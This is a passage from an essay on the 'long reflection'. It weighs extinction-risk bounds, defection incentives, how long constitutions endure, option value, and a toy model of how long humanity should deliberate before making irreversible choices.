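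If people would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over a reflection lasting N years, they could allow a risk of at most about 1 in N per century. Three centuries would require a risk of no more than 1 in 300 per century, and MacAskill's 10,000 years would require 1 in 10,000. Ord thinks nature alone poses that much risk, which would leave no room for war or engineered diseases. A million years would require 1 in a million, so people would also have to cut natural risk to a hundredth of Ord's estimate. If they accepted a 10% chance of catastrophe instead, each limit would be about ten times higher.

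An AI-assisted reflection lasting three years looks much safer. Even if the risk is 1 in 6 per century, it is only about 0.5% over three average years. But the years just after the first superintelligence would be riskier than average.

Only some of this risk counts against waiting. If an asteroid would be just as deadly after the reflection as during it, finishing sooner would not make people safer. Waiting adds to the danger only if it creates new risks or delays something that would make people safer, such as a settlement in space or an AI that could stop any pandemic.

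### How much danger comes from nature

The risk of human extinction can't be estimated by counting past cases, and a list of known hazards might be incomplete. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead start from how long humans have already survived. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They look for values of μ high enough to make survival to the present very unlikely.

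Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the species would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A less strict test excludes any risk that would have given the species less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving that long. The last two columns below extend each limit into the future.

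| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long | Upper limit on yearly risk | Over 10,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 11% | Nearly 100% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (using an older fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 137,000 | 7% | Nearly 100% |
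| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 1% | 68% |

These are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower. But they show how little we can learn from the past about a very long wait. Keeping the total risk to 1% over a million years requires a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million. To establish that by the less strict test, people would need a survival record of about 230 million years.

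Other evidence suggests that the true risk is well below most of these limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. If each would have killed every human, the risk over a million years would be about 3%. Mammal species die out more often than that, but most are less widespread than humans and have narrower diets.

The method has an obvious weakness. However dangerous the past was, anyone who studies it must have ancestors who survived it. To test how much this matters, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model the step from early humans to people who can date their own fossils. If that step happens at random, the strictest limit rises by only about a fifth, even when the step is extremely unlikely. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the few survivors would mostly be those who developed science unusually early,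 so they would find only a short history behind them.

We could learn nothing from the long record if science always took about 200,000 years to develop. Such a fixed schedule seems implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such modern behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

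The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that old hazards may interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The limits also cover only extinction. Nobody could have imposed a permanent worldwide dictatorship 100,000 years ago, so the survival of early humans is no evidence that one won't arise.

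Human-made dangers probably make up most of the total. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest limit in the table. Ord also gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Other researchers think that estimate is far too high for extinction, but at that rate the risk of such a catastrophe over a thousand years would be 29%, even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

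### When the risk rises or falls

Human-made risks are unlikely to stay constant. Suppose the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 per century. If it stayed there, the total risk over a thousand years would be 1%. If it halved every century, the total would never exceed about 0.2%, however long humanity waited. If it doubled every century, the total would reach 72% within a thousand years.

Ord expects the risk to fall because he thinks protecting the future could become part of ordinary morality within a generation, as environmentalism did. Arden Koehler, who interviewed him with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, replied that factory farming and climate change had kept getting worse even as more people cared about them. Ord pointed out that Britain had nearly stopped burning coal. The record on nuclear weapons is similarly mixed. Governments have cut the world's arsenals from more than 70,000 warheads in the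 1980s to about 12,500, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that tensions between nuclear powers have grown and important treaties have lapsed.

Biotechnology is the clearest reason to expect the risk to rise. As equipment gets cheaper and easier to use, more people will be able to make dangerous organisms. If 1,000 laboratories could each make a disease that would permanently end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of releasing it, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000 per century, just low enough for a 10,000-year reflection. If ten million people could make the disease at home, each with the same chance of releasing it, the risk would be 63% per century.

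A ban on radical new technologies would do little about this, because many of the techniques already exist. People would need better defenses, such as checks on everyone who orders DNA, and those defenses would have to work for the whole reflection. Ord describes a security failure at a British laboratory with the highest level of biological security, where a leaking pipe caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Officials renewed the laboratory's license, and two weeks later the virus leaked again.

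#### Not knowing the risk

Uncertainty about the risk makes surviving a long wait look more likely than the average estimate suggests. In the same interview, Ord compares risks of 50%, 2% and one in a million per century. If someone thinks the three equally likely, their average is about 17%, and at a constant 17% humanity would have practically no chance of surviving 10,000 years. But there is a one-in-three chance that the risk is tiny and humanity would almost certainly survive. Averaged across the three cases, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 38%.

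People would also learn something about which case they were in. After a thousand safe years, they could almost rule out a risk of 50% per century, but the one-in-a-million case would still be only slightly more likely than the 2% case. They would learn even less about dangers that had not yet appeared.

### A risk budget for all future centuries

Every generation might think its own small gamble acceptable, even if humanity could not survive many of them. A limit on total risk could prevent this. In a note to *The Precipice*, Ord mentions the possibility of keeping existential risk across all future centuries within a strict budget. He also suggests a softer commitment that, like a constitution, later generations could overturn only with great difficulty. An unbreakable budget would itself be a form of lock-in, and people might later discover a good reason to change it.

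Suppose humanity sets its risk budget at 1% for all time and allows each century a tenth less risk than the one before. The first century could then carry a risk of at most 0.1%, less than a hundredth of Ord's estimate for the present century. A reflection of 1,000 years would use about 65% of the budget, and one of 10,000 years nearly all of it. A long reflection would therefore have to carry less risk than this schedule allows, or the civilization that followed would have to be almost free of risk.

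The budget would also be very hard to check. Governments had nuclear weapons from 1945, but scientists did not recognize the danger of nuclear winter until the early 1980s. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Before then, even a careful estimate of the risk from nuclear war would have left out what may be the main way it could kill everyone. Ord's estimate for climate change, 1 in 1,000 this century, mostly reflects the chance that current models have missed something. To claim that it had reduced the total risk to 1 in 10,000 per century, a government would need to be confident that it had overlooked almost nothing.

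### Staying on one planet

As long as everyone lives on Earth, a single event can kill everyone. If the populations of Earth and a self-sufficient colony each had a 1% chance of dying out in any century, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing both in the same century would be 1 in 10,000. If only one died out, people from the other could resettle its world. This is an argument for settling space early, and for thinking that a reflection confined to Earth might increase the risks it was meant to avoid.

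Distance protects people from some dangers much better than from others. An asteroid that hit Earth would not harm a colony on Mars, and the colonists could try to keep out a plague by quarantining travelers. But a hostile superintelligence could send a signal to Mars in less than half an hour, and so could the followers of a dangerous ideology. A second planet would be most useful against natural disasters, which are probably the smallest part of the risk. Among human-made risks, it would help most against engineered pandemics, although a quarantine might fail if the disease took long enough to show symptoms.

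Settling other star systems is also one of the choices the reflection is supposed to delay. Even a radio message would take years to reach settlers around another star, and they could arm themselves long before anyone from Earth arrived. If people on Earth later concluded the settlement had been a mistake, they might have no way to undo it.

Settling only the Solar System seems a reasonable compromise. People on Mars could still take part in the debate, though each message would take up to about 22 minutes to arrive. Governments could keep a ban on interstellar probes, like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. But inspectors would have more places to watch, and there would perhaps be more governments with reasons to distrust one another.

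### Hanson's argument about ordinary change

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require something like a world government:

1. People's small choices tend to move together, because people share expectations and desires.
2. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes so deep that people could reverse them only at enormous cost.
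3. Such changes happen all the time.
4. Preventing them for centuries would therefore require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war.

The world's cities, for example, were rebuilt around the car without any parliament voting for it. Millions of people bought cars, shops moved to places where drivers could park, and after fifty years many people could not get to work without driving. A city could still tear up its roads and start again, but hardly any would accept the expense and disruption.

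Defenders of the long reflection can reply that only changes that are irreversible in principle have to wait. A city could get rid of its cars, but nobody could recall a probe traveling at almost the speed of light, because nothing sent later could catch it. Under this rule ordinary life could continue, but it is less clear which changes would have to wait. If a change counts as reversible however hard it is to undo, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible, and the rule would permit almost everything. If some changes count as irreversible because they are too hard to undo, someone has to decide which, and part of Hanson's problem returns.

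Ord replies that only a few radical technologies would wait, which makes the task much smaller. Inspectors would need to watch rocket launches and large computing centers, but not shops or households. They would have to do this everywhere for centuries, though, and the necessary computers would probably become smaller and cheaper during that time. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that slowing technology is extremely difficult in practice, because if one country holds back, others may run ahead, and he recommended against trying. He also said that slowing it would not be hard if humanity could act as one, and his long reflection seems to assume something close to that unity.

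Any authority strong enough to enforce the delay would itself be a danger. Ord worries that surveillance, better lie detection and genetic engineering might one day allow a small group to oppress everyone else permanently. If the authority had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being taken over by such a group, the chance over a thousand years would be 63%. Hanson also fears that people might grow so used to the arrangement that they never end it.

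The two replies show that a long reflection need not control every part of life. But if ordinary change continues, the people who make the final choice will have grown up in a world shaped by centuries of unplanned change, and their values will have changed with it.

### Value drift

Some of those changes in values may be improvements. The rest are value drift, which can happen without anyone having bad intentions. For example, a moral community might start at 1% of the population and grow 1% a year faster than everyone else because its members have more children. After fifty years it would still be less than 2% of the population, but after about 460 years it would be half. Its views might be right or wrong, but they would have spread regardless of how good the arguments for them were.

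Small changes that nobody notices could also accumulate. If each generation lost 1% of the sound values it inherited, for no good reason, about two thirds would remain after 1,000 years, but only about 2% after 10,000. Real losses wouldn't be so steady, and later generations might recover what earlier ones had lost. But they would first have to notice the loss, which would be harder if limits on physical progress had weakened their ability to reason, as *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns.

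Ord distinguishes a slow failure of this kind from an existential catastrophe. If humanity follows a bad path for millions of years but could turn back at any time, it has not lost its potential, although it may never use it. At any given moment, this makes drift less dangerous than a sudden lock-in, but over a very long reflection the result could be just as bad.

### Capture

A group could also capture the reflection by taking control of it and deliberately steering it toward the answer it wants. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai fears an early wrong turn of this kind, while Ord expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to avoid them.

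History only partly supports Ord. Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933, and by mid-July his party was the only legal one. Many Germans saw what was happening but could not stop it. His regime lasted twelve years, until other countries defeated it. A group that took control of a worldwide reflection in six months might keep control forever, because there would be no foreign armies to defeat it.

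Slow traps would give people more time, but they may also be harder to see. Each generation tends to treat the world it grew up in as normal. A council that gained a little more control over schools every decade might never do anything alarming enough to cause a revolt. To notice the change, people would need something to compare their own society with, such as old records or communities that had developed separately.

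The informal process Ord prefers would help protect the debate, because there would be no central committee to seize. It wouldn't protect the bans on superintelligence and interstellar probes, which need some central authority to enforce them. It would be safer to keep that authority out of the debate, so that the people who control the inspectors have no say over what anyone teaches or publishes.

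The danger of capture probably also varies during the reflection. If Dai is right, it is greatest at the beginning. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord suggests that people can discuss the ideal future calmly now because nobody can put their answer into practice, and that they may fight fiercely once they can. The end would then be dangerous too, so cutting a few centuries from the middle of a long reflection would do little to prevent capture, though it would leave less time for values to drift.

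## How long participants would keep it going

Even if no disaster or dictator cuts a long reflection short, the people taking part may stop. Whether they do depends on three things that people call patience. One is sacrifice, the willingness to give up benefits now. Another is deference, the willingness to let other people make the decision later. A revolutionary may give up everything for the future and still insist on choosing it himself. The third is stamina, the ability to stay interested in the questions, which a monk can lack even if he lives in poverty and obedience for sixty years.

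Ord's version would require a lot of sacrifice and deference, because people would go without superintelligence for centuries and leave the final decision to their descendants. It would require less stamina, since each generation would hand the work to the next. MacAskill's version could require less sacrifice, because people could already have the cures and comforts that superintelligence makes possible. But a digital mind that worked through 10,000 deliberative years would need more stamina than any human has shown.

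### Five hundred generations

Stocker doubts that the 500 generations living through MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection would make the sacrifices it requires. Waiting may be best for everyone who will ever live, taken together, but many of those living through the reflection would be better off without it. They would give up new technologies and die before the reflection brought its benefits. The first participants would be further in time from the people they were helping than we are from the builders of the Pyramids. Stocker quotes Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical who wrote about the failure of the 1848 revolutions: "A goal which is infinitely remote is no goal, only a deception".

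The strength of this objection depends on how long the reflection lasts. If the population is steady and people live L years on average, the share of all participants still alive when a reflection of T years ends is L / (L + T). With 80-year lives, that is 0.8% for 10,000 years, 7% for 1,000 years and 44% for a century.

Ord would answer that most of life continues, so each generation gives up less than Stocker suggests. How much less depends on which technology is banned. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so nobody who launched a probe toward it would live to hear that it had arrived. People living under a ban on such probes would lose almost nothing, but they could die as a result of a ban on superintelligence. A government that paid for research on Alzheimer's disease but outlawed any treatment that let people live past 120 would probably lose the next election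 once such treatments were close to ready.

Longer lives would give people a stake in the outcome. Stocker suggests extending lifespans until most participants could expect to see the end, but by the formula above, life expectancy would have to be as long as the reflection. Even with the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model, only about 12% of participants would see the end of a 10,000-year reflection. Stocker himself objects that whether to extend human life that much is the sort of question the reflection is supposed to decide.

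The rejoinder is a good objection to making longer lives a condition of starting the reflection. It is weaker if people assess each technology separately, as Ord proposes, because they could then adopt life extension early. They could also stop taking an anti-aging drug if they came to regret it, but the social effects would be harder to undo. If hardly anyone died, officials and professors from the reflection's first century might still hold their posts in its tenth, and the reflection would lose the new thinkers who make up for each generation's fading interest.

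People might also keep reflecting because they liked it. Herzen thought a goal had to be closer than the distant future, such as a laborer's wage or pleasure in the work. Stocker accepts that a long reflection could be wonderful for philosophers with time to read and think. Everyone else would need another reason to put up with the bans, such as confidence that the philosophers would listen to them.

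### The temptation to leave first

A single group that leaves may end the reflection for everyone, even if most of the world is patient. Stocker argues that leaving is selfishly rational for anyone who values being first to the galaxy more than the benefits of finishing the reflection. He compares this with the Allies in the Second World War, who may have had good reason to develop nuclear weapons before the Axis powers did, despite the danger to humanity.

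The more likely it seems that someone will leave the reflection, the less participants gain by waiting and the more attractive it becomes to leave first. Stocker concludes that if everyone knew that leaving was selfishly rational, everyone would also know that the reflection had no chance of being completed.

An example with invented numbers shows when this follows. Suppose a group values a completed reflection at 100, leaving first at 60 and being left behind at 0. If n years remain, and each year there is a chance q that somebody else leaves, then staying to the end is worth:

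100 × (1 − q)^n

The group is better off leaving whenever this is less than 60. It gains nothing by planning to leave next year instead, because somebody else may leave first.

| Years remaining | Value of staying if q = 0.01% | Value of staying if q = 0.1% | Value of staying if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5 | 95 | 61 |
| 100 | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 500 | 95 | 61 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 37 | 0 |
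| 10,000 | 37 | 0 | 0 |

At a yearly chance of 1%, the group should stay if 50 years remain and leave if 51 do. At 0.1%, it should stay if up to about 510 years remain. If the groups' opinion of one another doesn't change, the temptation to leave is greatest at the start and fades as the end approaches.

Suppose a century remains and every group puts the yearly chance at 0.1%. Staying is worth 90, so they all stay, and their trust turns out to be justified. Then a rumor about a secret launch site raises their estimate to 1%. Staying is now worth 37, and every group has a reason to leave before the others do, even if the rumor is false.

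Expecting the reflection to fail can therefore make it fail, but expecting it to succeed can also keep every group in it, so Stocker is wrong that the chance of completion must be zero. His conclusion holds if leaving first is worth more (say, 120) than a completed reflection, because a group would then leave even if it trusted all the others completely.

Superintelligence may be closer to that case than space settlement is. The first group to build it might be able to stop anyone else from building it, whereas settlers who leave early in a slow ship may arrive to find that people in a faster ship got there first.

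Governments could make leaving first less valuable. If inspectors had a 50% chance of stopping a group that tried to leave, and a stopped group got nothing, leaving first would be worth 30 instead of 60. At a yearly chance of 1%, the group would then stay if 119 or fewer years remained. Stocker thinks preventing such departures would require authoritarian institutions, much as Hanson thinks preventing irreversible change would require a world government.

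Enforcement would not be enough to keep a group in the reflection if it learned near the end that the verdict was going against it. If the completed reflection were now worth only 40 to that group, and leaving were still worth 60, it would leave even with one day left. The final years would be safer if every side could expect a tolerable result, such as the equal shares of the universe that MacAskill once described.

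### How long deliberate arrangements last

Nobody has tried a long reflection, but people have often tried to bind their descendants. National constitutions are a useful comparison because they depend on later generations obeying limits they did not choose. In letters to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson objected that the "dead should not govern the living", and he used actuarial tables to propose that constitutions expire after 19 years (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2009, introduction). Madison saw more merit in a constitution that lasted.

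In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a statistical study of constitutions written since 1789, Elkins and colleagues find that only half last more than 19 years. They note in the *Conclusion* how closely this matches Jefferson's proposal. An earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), counts 792 constitutional systems in independent states up to 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force.

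Elkins reports in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) that a constitution's yearly risk of ending peaks at about 27 in 1,000 in its fifteenth year and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by its fiftieth. If the risk stayed at that level, a constitution that had reached 50 would have a 13% chance of lasting another century and practically no chance of lasting another thousand years.

These averages hide large differences between countries. Haiti and the Dominican Republic have produced about 7% of all constitutions, and the reviewer in *Book Review* (2009) suspects the average would be at least a bit longer without them. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones finds that constitutions last 43 years on average in Western Europe, the United States and Canada. But a worldwide ban would have to hold in unstable countries too, at least in those that could build the forbidden technology.

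Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements of constitutions to leaders who want more power than the constitution allows. Leaders are more tempted during wars and other crises, and less tempted when they expect courts, rivals or citizens to resist. Constitutions that are easy to amend are also less likely to be replaced, because leaders can change them instead of discarding them. A ban on building superintelligence would face the same danger, since a president who feared losing a war would have a strong motive to break it.

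Norway's constitution, adopted in 1814, is one of the oldest still in force. Ginsburg and Melton studied it for its bicentennial in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014), with funding from the Norwegian foreign ministry. They credit its survival mainly to how easily Norwegians can change it, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Norwegians have amended it several hundred times. Members of parliament propose a change after one general election and can vote on it only after the next, so voters have a say in between. *The Netherlands Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2015) gives a similar explanation for the survival of the Dutch constitution of 1815, which evolved gradually as the country's needs changed.

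The people running a long reflection could copy this flexibility in their rules for debate, but less easily in a ban on irreversible steps. A later Norwegian parliament can repeal a bad amendment, but nobody can recall a probe that left during a two-week gap in enforcement. The ban would have to hold without a break, which is more than a country needs from its constitution.

In another way, the figure of 19 years is too pessimistic, because a new constitution often keeps much of the old one. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* compared 92 features of each text and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, but its government remained authoritarian under nearly all of them. Successive treaties might likewise keep a ban on interstellar probes in force for much longer than any single treaty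 lasted.

Old institutions also give a misleading impression of what makes institutions last. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) begin *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of their book, with Jeanne Calment, who smoked until she was 117 and died at 122. Her long life is not evidence that smoking helps people live longer, and they regard the United States Constitution as a similar oddity. The Constitution is short, hard to amend and the work of a small elite, while their data suggest that constitutions last longer if they are detailed and flexible and if many people help to make them. Anyone who studied only the American case might recommend the opposite.

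Some constitutions would reach a great age by luck alone. If half of them failed every 19 years, whatever their design, about 2.6% would last a century, or 23 out of 900. The Local reports that 14 of roughly 900 have lasted that long, but many of the others were adopted less than a century ago. Norway's example is therefore weak evidence by itself. The larger study's support for flexibility is more convincing because it also includes constitutions that failed. But it covers little more than two centuries, so we can't infer from it how any arrangement would fare over ten thousand years.

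Japan offers a closer parallel to a deliberate ban. From the 1630s to the 1850s, its rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad and limited European trade to a single port. The policy lasted about ten generations and collapsed after American warships arrived. A worldwide reflection would face no foreign powers. But Japan's rulers enforced the travel ban with the death penalty, so the case is weak evidence about whether people would keep such a ban willingly.

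### Losing interest and losing the way

A ban can stay in force long after everyone has stopped thinking about the questions it was meant to leave open. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor considers what could go wrong for someone who withdraws from the world to work out what she values. He imagines her in a comfortable retreat, perhaps a mansion by a lake, while the outside world is paused. A superintelligent adviser can set up experiments in virtual reality, and she can run copies of herself to see how they would think after a different life.

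The huge range of options and the unusual length of time might alienate a participant until she breaks down. She might also lock in values on impulse, just to end the reflection. Or she might ask for an experiment on how to weigh pleasure against pain, and find centuries later that she has spent the whole time in pleasure simulations and forgotten many of her ideals.

Someone who reflects alone may get lonely and bored, but if she brings friends, she may drift toward their values out of sympathy or a wish to impress them. If she makes copies of herself, they may refuse to take part in her experiments. Gloor thinks people could avoid these pitfalls in theory but might find it hard in practice.

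She may also lose her sense of moral urgency. Gloor cites Nate Soares's essay *On Caring*, which describes the desperation people feel when they see how many terrible problems need solving. That desperation leads some of them to devote their lives to a cause. In the retreat there are no poor people to help and no factory farms to close, so reflection might feel less like a mission and more like finally writing a novel, which people often leave unfinished when they have no deadline.

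A whole society has some protection against these failures, because others can carry on if one philosopher breaks down, and the old questions will be new to young people. Ord's version would also leave people plenty of urgent causes, because poverty and disease would continue during the debate. MacAskill's version, with obedient machines running the economy, looks more like Gloor's retreat.

But a society can also fail all at once. AI-designed entertainment might distract nearly everyone, or a parliament worn out by a century of argument might adopt the most popular doctrine just to finish. Such a decision would be hard to tell from success, because the reflection would have produced a verdict and most people would be glad it was over.

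### Growing used to a static world

People might instead grow so used to a static world that they never end the reflection, as Hanson fears. Stocker asks why anyone would want to end a shared philosophical project that had gone well for 10,000 years. Going without a technology would probably get easier with time, since few people miss something that nobody they know has used. Inspectors and professional philosophers would also depend on the reflection for their jobs.

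Gloor suggests another reason why reflection might not end. Someone who stays completely open-minded may never reach a conclusion, because the right answer may never become obvious. At some point she has to commit to certain principles. A society that had spent centuries learning to keep every question open might be especially bad at this.

Hanson worries most about a rule that lets a small group block the reflection from ending. Suppose ten blocs vote on whether to stop, and each independently has an 80% chance of voting yes. If all ten must agree, the chance of stopping is 11%. If seven are enough, it is 88%. But the seven-vote rule would also let an impatient majority stop in the first decade, when the temptation to leave would be strongest.

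## Combining the factors into an estimate of length

Humanity should continue a long reflection as long as another year of learning adds more to the value of the final choice than that year risks or loses. Suppose the chance of a good choice is 50%, and another century would raise it to 51%. That is a 2% relative improvement in humanity's prospects, so humanity should continue reflecting even if the century carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the chance is already 98% and another century would raise it only to 98.5%, the same risk outweighs the gain.

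This rule can mislead anyone who looks only one year ahead. If people first had to spend a century fixing the flaws that Dai lists, the reflection would seem pointless when judged a year at a time. But a century of preparation with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would be well worth the risk if it later helped raise the chance of a good choice from 10% to 50%. People therefore need to compare whole plans as well as single years.

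### The economics of irreversible decisions

Economists worked out the principle in the 1970s for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and its benefits are uncertain. Suppose a dam would make a valley worth 100. If the valley stays wild, it is equally likely to be worth 160 or 20, and researchers will know which in ten years.

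The wild valley is worth 90 on average, so a planner who goes by averages will build the dam now. A planner who waits can keep the valley wild if it turns out to be worth 160 and build the dam otherwise. That plan is worth 130 on average, before subtracting the loss from delay. The extra 30 over building now is the option value of waiting, so the planner should wait if the loss from ten years without the dam would be less than 30.

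Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same reasoning to firms, which should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of what they would learn by waiting.

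Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) compares a chance to invest with a stock option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) proves that this approach is formally equivalent to the one Arrow and Fisher had used for land. In both, postponing a decision is valuable only because people learn while they wait and are still free to act on what they learn. A century would therefore add no option value to a long reflection if nobody learned anything, or if the authorities had already decided to ignore whatever philosophers learned.

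OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise counts this extra value only when there is an irreversible decision, uncertainty and an opportunity to learn. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) models irreversible decisions by living things and machines, and finds that delay is best when the options are hard to tell apart at first and fairly little is lost by waiting. Both conditions plausibly hold for a decision about galaxies if the risk of catastrophe is low.

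The planner in the dam example knows what she wants and is unsure only how to get it. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) comes closer to the long reflection by assuming that people don't know what they will prefer in the future. It finds that this uncertainty can be a strong reason for conservation, and that under some conditions it has the same effect as a lower discount rate. But preferences can change without improving, so a model of the long reflection also needs some measure of whether people are learning.

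### A simple model

The following model is an original illustration, and all of its inputs are invented. Let T be the length of the reflection in calendar years. The chance of a good choice at the end is:

q(T) = 1 − a·e^(−kT)

Here, a is the chance that humanity would choose badly today, and k is the speed of learning. If k is 1/1,000 per year, the chance of a bad choice halves every 693 years.

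Waiting also adds a yearly risk r of losing the future, so the chance that the future survives the wait is e^(−rT). If only a good choice has value, the value of the plan is proportional to:

V(T) = e^(−rT) × (1 − a·e^(−kT))

The best length follows in three steps:

1. V stops rising when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a good choice equals the yearly risk: a·k·e^(−kT) / (1 − a·e^(−kT)) = r.
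2. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a(k + r)·e^(−kT) = r.
3. Taking logarithms gives the best length, T* = (1/k) × ln[a(k + r)/r].

If the logarithm is negative, the best length is zero. The size of the future again cancels out.

Suppose humanity would have only a 10% chance of choosing well today, so a = 0.9, and that k = 1/1,000.

| Risk added by waiting | Best length | Chance of a good choice by then | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of both |
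|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per century (r = 10^−6 per year) | 6,800 years | 99.9% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 per century (r = 10^−5) | 4,500 years | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 per century (r = 10^−4) | 2,300 years | 91% | 80% | 72% |
| 1 in 6 per century | 330 years | 35% | 55% | 19% |

The last row uses Ord's estimate of the total risk this century. Even at that level, people should reflect for 330 years, because doing so raises their prospects from 10% to 19%. But they would do far better to reduce the risk first. Waiting is worthwhile unless it adds a risk of more than 0.9% a year, or about 59% per century.

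Other losses can also go into r. Galaxies moving out of reach add only about one part in 5 billion a year, too little to make a visible difference, but pure time preference has a large effect. Adding a discount rate of 0.1% a year to a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century shortens the best reflection from 4,500 years to about 580. A rate of 1% a year rules out any reflection.

Stopping somewhat too early or too late has a limited effect on the chance of success. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the best plan has a 95% chance of success. Reflecting for half as long lowers that to 89%, and for twice as long to 91%. MacAskill's 10,000 years would give about 90%, but his million years would give almost no chance of success, because humanity would probably not survive the wait. The model's best lengths are similar to the "thousands of years" that Ord prefers, but this isn't evidence for his figure,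 because k = 1/1,000 already assumes that moral learning takes millennia.

### Why the speed of learning matters more than the risk

In the formula, k divides the whole logarithm, while r has most of its effect inside the logarithm. If the risk is small and k is 1/1,000, cutting the risk by 90% adds only about 2,300 years to the best length, regardless of the starting risk. Changing the speed of learning has a much larger effect. The next table keeps the risk at 1 in 1,000 per century.

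| Speed of learning (k, per year) | Best length | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 91 years | 99.9% |
| 1/100 | 680 years | 99% |
| 1/1,000 | 4,500 years | 95% |
| 1/10,000 | 22,900 years | 72% |
| 1/100,000 | 58,800 years | 28% |
| 1/1,000,000 | No reflection | 10% |

Learning 100 times faster than in the main example cuts the best length from 4,500 years to 91. The reduction is less than 100-fold because fast learners can pursue smaller improvements before the risk outweighs them. With learning 333 times faster, roughly the speed-up that *For A Deep Reflection* implies, the best length would be about 31 years. Learning would have to be more than 4,000 times faster to bring the best length down to three years.

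These figures assume that faster learning leaves the yearly risk unchanged. If machines also made the yearly risk 100 times greater, the best length would be 45 years, but the chance of success would still be 95%, the same as for the 4,500-year reflection.

Very slow learning also favors a short wait, as Bostrom finds for safety research. If a is 0.9 and the risk is 1 in 1,000 per century, the best length is at most about 61,000 years at any speed of learning. If learning is slower than the speed that gives this maximum, the best length is shorter, because waiting longer would lose too much of the future for each small improvement. A reflection of a million years could be best only if waiting added a risk of less than about 1 in 16,000 per century, which is below Ord's estimate for natural risk alone.

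### If learning has a long tail

In the model so far, each halving of the chance of a bad choice takes the same time. Later halvings might take longer, because people solve the easier problems first. A curve of this kind is:

q(T) = 1 − a/(1 + T/1,000)

The chance of a bad choice now halves in the first 1,000 years. Halving it again takes another 2,000 years, and the next halving takes 4,000. The best length comes from the same rule as before. With u = 1 + T/1,000, it is the solution of:

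u(u − a) = a/(1,000·r)

| Risk added by waiting | Best length, steady learning | Best length, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per century | 6,800 years | 29,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 per century | 4,500 years | 9,000 years |
| 1 in 100 per century | 2,300 years | 2,500 years |
| 1 in 6 per century | 330 years | 280 years |

The best length is now much more sensitive to risk. When the risk is already low, reducing it to a tenth makes the best reflection about three times as long, instead of adding a fixed 2,300 years. There is always something useful left to learn, so continuing is more worthwhile when the risk is lower. Even so, a million-year reflection would be best only at a risk of about 1 in 11 million per century.

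People would find it very hard to tell whether they were on the steady-learning curve or the long-tail curve. Starting from 10%, the chance of a good choice after fifty years would be 14.4% and 14.3% respectively. After 500 years it would be 45% and 40%. The gap would become wide only after thousands of years, when the chances would be 99% and 85%.

### If the reflection breaks down

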